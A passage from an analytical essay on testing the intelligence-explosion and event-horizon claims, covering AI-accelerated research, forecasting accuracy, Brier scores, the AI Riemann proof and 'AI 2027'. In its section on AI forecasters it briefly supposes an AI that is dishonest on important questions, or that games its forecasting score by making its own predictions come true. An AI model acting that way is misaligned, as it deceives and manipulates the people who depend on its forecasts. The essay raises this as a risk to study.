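Whether this bears on the strong claim depends on what happens next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) But so far, a jump to a new steady pace would look the same as the start of a runaway acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that the acceleration won't stop early, but hardly any evidence about what happens after several more doublings.

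Even people with inside access can disagree about whether a company's models have crossed a threshold the company set. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have less evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one step up, but that this position is untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

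### The case that improvements get harder

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. In one model by Bostrom, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months. Very few quantities have grown like that, and those that did usually leveled off. Thorstad doesn't dispute that AI may approach human intelligence, but concludes that the intelligence explosion claim starts out improbable and needs excellent evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations.

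One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of chip researchers fell eighteenfold, and they kept Moore's law going only with large increases in labor and money.

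Robin Hanson made much the same objection in 1998, also using chip design as an example. He argued that as the easy improvements run out, a smarter designer may need all its extra ability just to keep up the old pace. But the chip example supports the intelligence explosion claim. If performance doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. To sustain that while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort had to grow about eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. So each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of performance, in line with the figure that Davidson and colleagues use. Ideas got harder to find, but far more slowly than chips improved. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, with nothing else limiting them, progress would have accelerated. Falling productivity is therefore not an objection in itself, because *r*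 already includes its effect.

Drug research is a much better example for Thorstad, and nobody knows yet whether AI research at advanced levels will resemble chips or drugs. Even if *r* was 5 in the past, it could fall below 1 as the remaining improvements ran out, and Hanson's objection gets stronger the further a machine has already improved. So the reply shows that an explosion is compatible with diminishing productivity, but it doesn't meet Thorstad's demand for evidence that rapid growth would continue over many orders of magnitude.

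In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the science fiction author and futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If each improvement triggers only 0.1 to 0.2 further ones, feedback adds 11% to 25% to the progress people make in other ways.

Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, is evidence that AI progress has sped up, but it doesn't refute Naam's estimate of the loop. AI models get better partly because people buy more chips for them, so the help they give can grow quickly even if the loop would soon die out without the extra chips. Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 and Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 lie on opposite sides of the dividing line. The data can't be constraining these estimates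 much if careful people differ by at least a factor of six.

### Why more data may not settle it

Early on, an explosion can look very much like growth that later levels off. Suppose one quantity grows exponentially, and another starts out at the same rate but has a ceiling 1,000 times its present level. When the first has grown eightfold, the second is less than 1% behind, and no benchmark is accurate enough to detect that difference. When the first has grown a thousandfold, the second has reached only half its level, but a difference detected that late would give little warning of an explosion.

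Inputs also grow at the same time as outputs. A company's algorithms might double in efficiency every year while its chips also double every year and its researchers double every two years. Each doubling of researchers might yield two doublings of efficiency while the chips contribute nothing, or each doubling of chips might yield one doubling of efficiency while the researchers contribute nothing. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, however long it gets. Yet an unlimited supply of AI researchers would set off a software explosion if the first is right and make no difference if the second is.

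Tests become harder to interpret as machines pass human level, because people write the benchmarks and two machines that get full marks may still differ enormously. Marcus Hutter argued that people observing a simulated world from outside might see very fast change without being able to recognize it as intelligence. They might be unable to tell whether its inhabitants were getting smarter or only running faster. The inhabitants' messages might not help, since well-compressed data look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress them.

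Hutter's problem is worst when the machines have little contact with people. Mathematicians knew that the Unique Games proof was an achievement because they had tried for years to find one and failed. But solving old problems shows only that a machine is at least good enough to solve them, not whether it is slightly better than us or a thousand times better. The strong claim depends on that difference.

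*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. It finds that the existing evidence is insufficient and that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Regular reports using the same measures would at least help outsiders see whether AI's contribution was compounding.

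A controlled experiment could provide stronger evidence. A laboratory could give AI systems a fixed set of chips and no human help, let them improve their own software through several rounds, and time each round. If each round took less time than the last to produce the same gain, *r* would be above 1 under those conditions, and growth in staff or hardware could not explain the speedup. The experiment might be fairly safe with small models, but the result might not hold for large ones. Testing the most capable models would be much more informative, but a positive result would mean that the laboratory had started an intelligence explosion.

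## How can the event horizon claim be tested?

The event horizon claim is about how well people can forecast, so testing it requires collecting forecasts and later comparing them with what happened.

Testing of the strong horizon claim can't begin until smarter-than-human minds exist, and people may disagree about whether they do. In 2024, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). An AI proved it in November 2026. Forecasts for 2027 already test the strong claim if superintelligence arrived that month, as Elon Musk announced, but not if we are still on the eve of the singularity, as Sam Altman thinks.

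Once people agree that such minds exist, the strong claim is easy to refute. A single successful forecast is enough, as long as it is useful, not trivial (that the sun will rise doesn't count), and not just lucky. If 1,000 people each make a wild guess with a 1% chance of being right, about ten of them will be, so a convincing refutation would need a forecaster or method that repeatedly beats chance.

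No number of failed forecasts would prove the strong claim, because it is about what people can predict, and a better method might work where every earlier one failed. But if good forecasters had tried for 50 years and never beaten chance, it would be reasonable to believe the claim.

Some claims that sound purely philosophical can be partly tested. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the example of Thomas Nagel's argument that humans can never understand what it is like to be a bat. If Nagel is right, and we could make a bat smarter and talk with it, our understanding would at some point reach an impasse. Vinge's claim could be tested in a similar way. A machine would explain its plans to one group of people but not to another, and both groups would forecast what it will do next. If the first group forecasts no better than the second, this supports Vinge's claim,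 provided the explanation was honest and clear.

### Forecast skill

The weak horizon claim is easier to test because it is comparative. Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they extend, and the weak claim implies that they will lose accuracy sooner once smarter minds exist.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of probabilities:

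*B* = (1/*N*) · Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. Forecast skill therefore compares the score with *B*₀, the score of a simple baseline such as past frequencies:

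skill = 1 − *B*/*B*₀

Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than the baseline, and negative for worse ones.

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of ten events will happen, first five years ahead and then one year ahead. Three of the ten happen, the same proportion as for such events in the past.

| Forecast | Probability given to the 3 events that happened | Probability given to the 7 that didn't | Brier score | Skill |
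|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0 |
| One year ahead | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.74 |
| Five years ahead | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.136 | 0.35 |

Now suppose that after smarter minds arrive, equally good forecasters answering similar questions have a skill of 0.35 one year ahead and 0 five years ahead. This would be strong evidence for the weak horizon claim. It would also count against the strong claim, because a skill of 0.35 at one year is useful.

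The baseline can mislead in times of rapid change. Suppose that events that used to happen 30% of the time now happen 60% of the time. If the baseline forecast stays at 30%, its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.33. The skill of a forecaster who scored 0.25 in both periods would then rise from −0.19 to 0.24, even though their forecasts were no more accurate. A test should therefore report the Brier scores as well as the skill.

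Choosing the questions is also difficult. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, tried to learn how accurate old long-range forecasts had been and found many too vague to judge. People also tend to write questions about whatever seems uncertain at the time, so this year's questions may be harder than last year's for reasons unrelated to smarter minds.

### How well people forecast before 2025

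People had no skill at predicting some things to begin with. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 predictions, dating back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. People made this forecast decades apart, so it carried very little information about when AI would arrive. If people are just as bad at such questions after smarter minds arrive, that won't support the weak horizon claim.

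Slow-moving political questions suit the test better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analyzes forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

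The study scored how well forecasters told apart events that happened and events that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score measures whether forecasters put events in the right order, so someone whose probabilities are all far too high can still do well. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) gives specialists on nuclear weapons a score of 0.97 at 25 years, against 0.89 for generalists, while forecasts about borders scored 0.86 at five years. How far ahead people can forecast well depends heavily on the subject, so a fair test has to compare forecasts on the same subject before and after smarter minds arrive.

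Forecasts about AI were relatively poor even when AI was much weaker. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) studied 69 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, drawn from a set that looked from six months to more than six years ahead. The average score was 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. But about 70% of the forecasts scored better than total uncertainty would have. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and publications.

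In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Combining the forecasts made them much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend.

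The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Large errors like this are normal even when no superhuman intelligence is involved.

### When would AI solve a great mathematical problem?

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Another is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have well-behaved solutions.

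AI researchers thought such results were decades away. In a 2023 survey described in VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of this kind. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054, so a year of AI progress had not brought the expected date any closer.

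In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Their median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. They disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 on the Brier scale and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

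Some of the low forecasts may reflect the rules of the question more than doubts about AI. Several respondents pointed out that the prize can't be awarded until at least two years after publication. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which had a median forecast of December 2035, counts a proof only if the AI worked independently and the proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge steered Claude for part of the work, so even the Riemann proof might not count.

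But the Metaculus question on the Riemann hypothesis itself was only about when somebody would settle it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the forecast was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 just before the announcement. Häggström adds that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

A nine-year error a few days before the event has more ordinary explanations than an event horizon. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. According to the timeline in Alpöge's letter, the work built on a result that OpenAI had announced on October 6, and it was finished by November 16, so outsiders didn't know about the answer for the last four days. People who followed the field closely were also less confident that the proof was far off. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved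 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that somebody at a dinner the evening before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, because AI had already proved partial results.

Others suggested that the problem was easier than expected. Häggström quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who accepted this but replied that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might then be easier than expected too. This is a reasonable warning about an intelligence explosion, but it has little to do with the event horizon claim, because people can learn from such a surprise and expect the next result sooner.

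Forecasters seem to have learned quickly. Mowshowitz reports that within a week, prediction market odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) He thought 5% had been too low, but the jump was an overreaction.

Jumps like this can reveal bad forecasts long before anyone knows the outcomes. If a forecaster's probabilities are reliable, at least half of the events that ever reach 50% will happen. Only 5% of events that start at 5% will happen, so at most 10% of them can ever reach 50%. If far more than 10% do, either the early forecasts are too low or the later ones are too high. A single jump is weak evidence, but researchers could count such jumps every year and see whether they become more common as AI advances.

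### Grading "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a detailed scenario that runs from 2025 through the arrival of superhuman AI. Its later chapters are therefore forecasts from across Vinge's horizon. If they turn out broadly right, they will refute the strong claim. (2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI in the team's view, but their median forecasts were later.)

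So far, we can only test predictions about the period before an intelligence explosion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to roughly 75% in July 2026. They had expected a score of 85% on a software engineering benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. They had also expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. These results call for some caution because the forecasters graded themselves, but they had published their predictions in advance and included numbers.

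A forecast that errs mostly by expecting events too soon is mild evidence against an event horizon. Someone who read the scenario in April 2025 and assumed that everything would take 50% longer would have been well prepared for 2026.

The forecast dates are less stable. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of AI that companies would value more than all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

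Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters predicted AI capabilities well and politics badly. In "AI 2027", China centralizes its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, agents and the cost of training runs fairly well, but wrongly expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks. Nardo expects politics to matter increasingly for AI development, so forecasts about AI should get worse.

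Nardo also thinks forecasts are already less precise. The 2021 scenario described a single future five years ahead, while "AI 2027" looked only two years ahead and gave two endings and a wide range of dates. The weak horizon claim predicts this sort of shrinking, but a wider range may also mean the forecaster has become more honest about uncertainty. The political mistakes were about what humans would do, so superior minds can't explain them.

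### Vinge's dates and symptoms

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves four years. Its arrival by then would make his timing a good forecast, made decades ahead, and its absence would make his timing wrong. Neither outcome would show whether anyone can predict what happens after such intelligence arrives, so neither would test the event horizon claim.

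Even a successful forecast might be partly luck. The middle of Vinge's window was about 24 years away, close to the 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found to be a popular answer, and someone who always gives that answer will eventually be right. To his credit, Vinge named fixed dates to avoid this problem, because he knew that enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. But he said only that a date outside the window would surprise him. He gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for his forecast.

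He also listed symptoms that people should see as the singularity approaches:

| Symptom | State in late 2026 | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher-level jobs | Well under way in programming and mathematics | Capable machines |
| Lasting technological unemployment | No large effect on overall employment yet | Machines cheaper or better than people at most work |
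| Radical ideas spread faster and soon seem commonplace | Plausible, but hard to measure | Rapid change |
| The best research groups no longer lack skilled staff | Partly, since AI leads a growing share of the research | Feedback, as in the weak explosion claim |
| Powerful software grows by methods closer to biology than to engineering | Yes, since developers train the best systems instead of writing their rules | Continued progress |
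| Creative people other than science fiction writers can't imagine the future | Unclear | A horizon |

The entry on unemployment relies on Todd, who wrote in October 2026 that AI hadn't yet had large effects on employment or economic output, as most forecasters had expected. In his 1998 replies, Vinge said that jobs moving to new sectors wouldn't count and that the unemployment had to be persistent, so a few years of high unemployment wouldn't be enough.

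The symptom about software has held up best. Vinge expected engineering to stay conventional and fully predictable if better hardware barely improved software, an idea he called Murphy's Counterpoint. If the singularity was coming, he expected large systems best described in animal terms. Neural networks fit that description rather well, although they took longer than the ten or fifteen years he had in mind.

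Most of these symptoms indicate capable machines or rapid change, and they could appear even in a world that people forecast well. Vinge predicted mass unemployment decades in advance. Only the last symptom is about foresight, and it depends on how writers feel. Researchers could make it more objective by asking novelists for forecasts and scoring them later.

### Why forecasts fail

A forecast may fail because the forecaster was unskilled, because progress sped up, or because people can't understand the minds involved. Only the last explanation supports Vinge's version of the horizon claim.

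If poor forecasting explains the errors, forecasters should also make mistakes on subjects where AI plays no part, and simple rules should beat them. Both were true in the 2022 tournament. Their errors should also shrink when they use better methods or update more often. Häggström's and Mowshowitz's accounts of the Riemann forecasts fit this explanation quite well.

When progress speeds up, forecasters mostly err by expecting things too late. Todd found this for almost every group he scored over the 18 months to October 2026. For example, he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 33% on a hard programming benchmark in 2030, and a model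 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

Experts still underestimated the pace of AI progress in the spring of 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they predicted the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 at the start of the survey. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

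Consistent errors are easy to correct. Todd suggests that anyone who took AI company leaders' forecasts and read "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. If a simple correction makes forecasts accurate again, people had only misjudged the speed of change, and the future hasn't become unpredictable.

Forecasting errors caused by minds we can't follow should look different. They would be largest where machines are already much better than people, and would remain after forecasters had corrected for speed. They would go in both directions, since people wouldn't know which way to adjust. Experts would also lose their advantage over everyone else. In the 2025 panel, experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers about the Millennium problems, which is a hint of this. But they were forecasting when AI would become good enough to solve them, and nobody had much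 experience with that, so experts may never have had an advantage.

The record up to late 2026 therefore fits faster progress and ordinary forecasting errors better than a horizon of Vinge's kind. But it mostly covers the time before machines surpassed people at nearly everything, so it couldn't have shown much of such a horizon. The studies also used different questions, people and scoring rules, so they can't show whether forecasting skill is falling. Asking a panel of forecasters the same kinds of questions every year, one and five years ahead, could provide that evidence.

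### Would AI forecasters move the horizon?

People with a good enough AI adviser might be able to predict further ahead than people without one. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes contests between forecasting bots and Metaculus's professional forecasters. The bots were scored relative to the professionals, with negative scores meaning that the professionals did better. The bots' average score was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth, −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.0 in the second. The 95% intervals overlap, so the bots may not have fallen further behind, but there is no sign that they were catching up. According to the post, individual bots also still trailed the professionals on Metaculus's current leaderboard.

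Several papers report that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters, but they mostly test models on questions about past events. A model can do well on such a test if information from after the event leaks into its training data or search results, so the post describes those comparisons as unreliable. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also disputes optimistic accounts of AI forecasting and recommends combining superforecasters with AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

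AI has also been poor at predicting AI progress. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the probability of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone might be asking.

AI forecasters may soon get better, since other AI abilities have improved so fast. Researchers could test whether this moves the horizon by giving the same questions to people alone, people with AI help and AI alone. If people with AI help keep their forecasting skill while unaided people lose theirs, the horizon applies only to unaided people. But users would have to trust forecasts they couldn't yet check, and an AI with a good record on easy questions might still be dishonest on important ones. A powerful AI could also get an excellent Brier score by making its own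 forecasts come true.

### What each combination would look like

The table below uses the strong explosion claim and the weak horizon claim, and assumes that smarter-than-human minds have arrived. The two cases with an explosion would be hard to tell apart at first, because in both, developments would come sooner than people expected. The difference would show after forecasters had adjusted to the new speed.

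| | Pace of AI progress | Human forecasts over a fixed number of years | After correcting for speed | Effect of studying the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion and horizon | Each doubling of capability comes sooner, without more people or chips | Skill falls sharply | Skill stays low, with errors in both directions | Little, because better machines replace them too soon |
| Explosion without horizon | Each doubling comes sooner, without more people or chips | Dates are too late at first, but broad outcomes are often right | Skill returns to about its old level | People learn the machines' goals and can predict results |
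| Horizon without explosion | Steady or slowing | Skill falls although progress isn't speeding up | No change, since speed wasn't the problem | Skill recovers slowly, if at all |
| Neither | Steady or slowing | Skill stays about the same | No change | People keep up with what the machines do |
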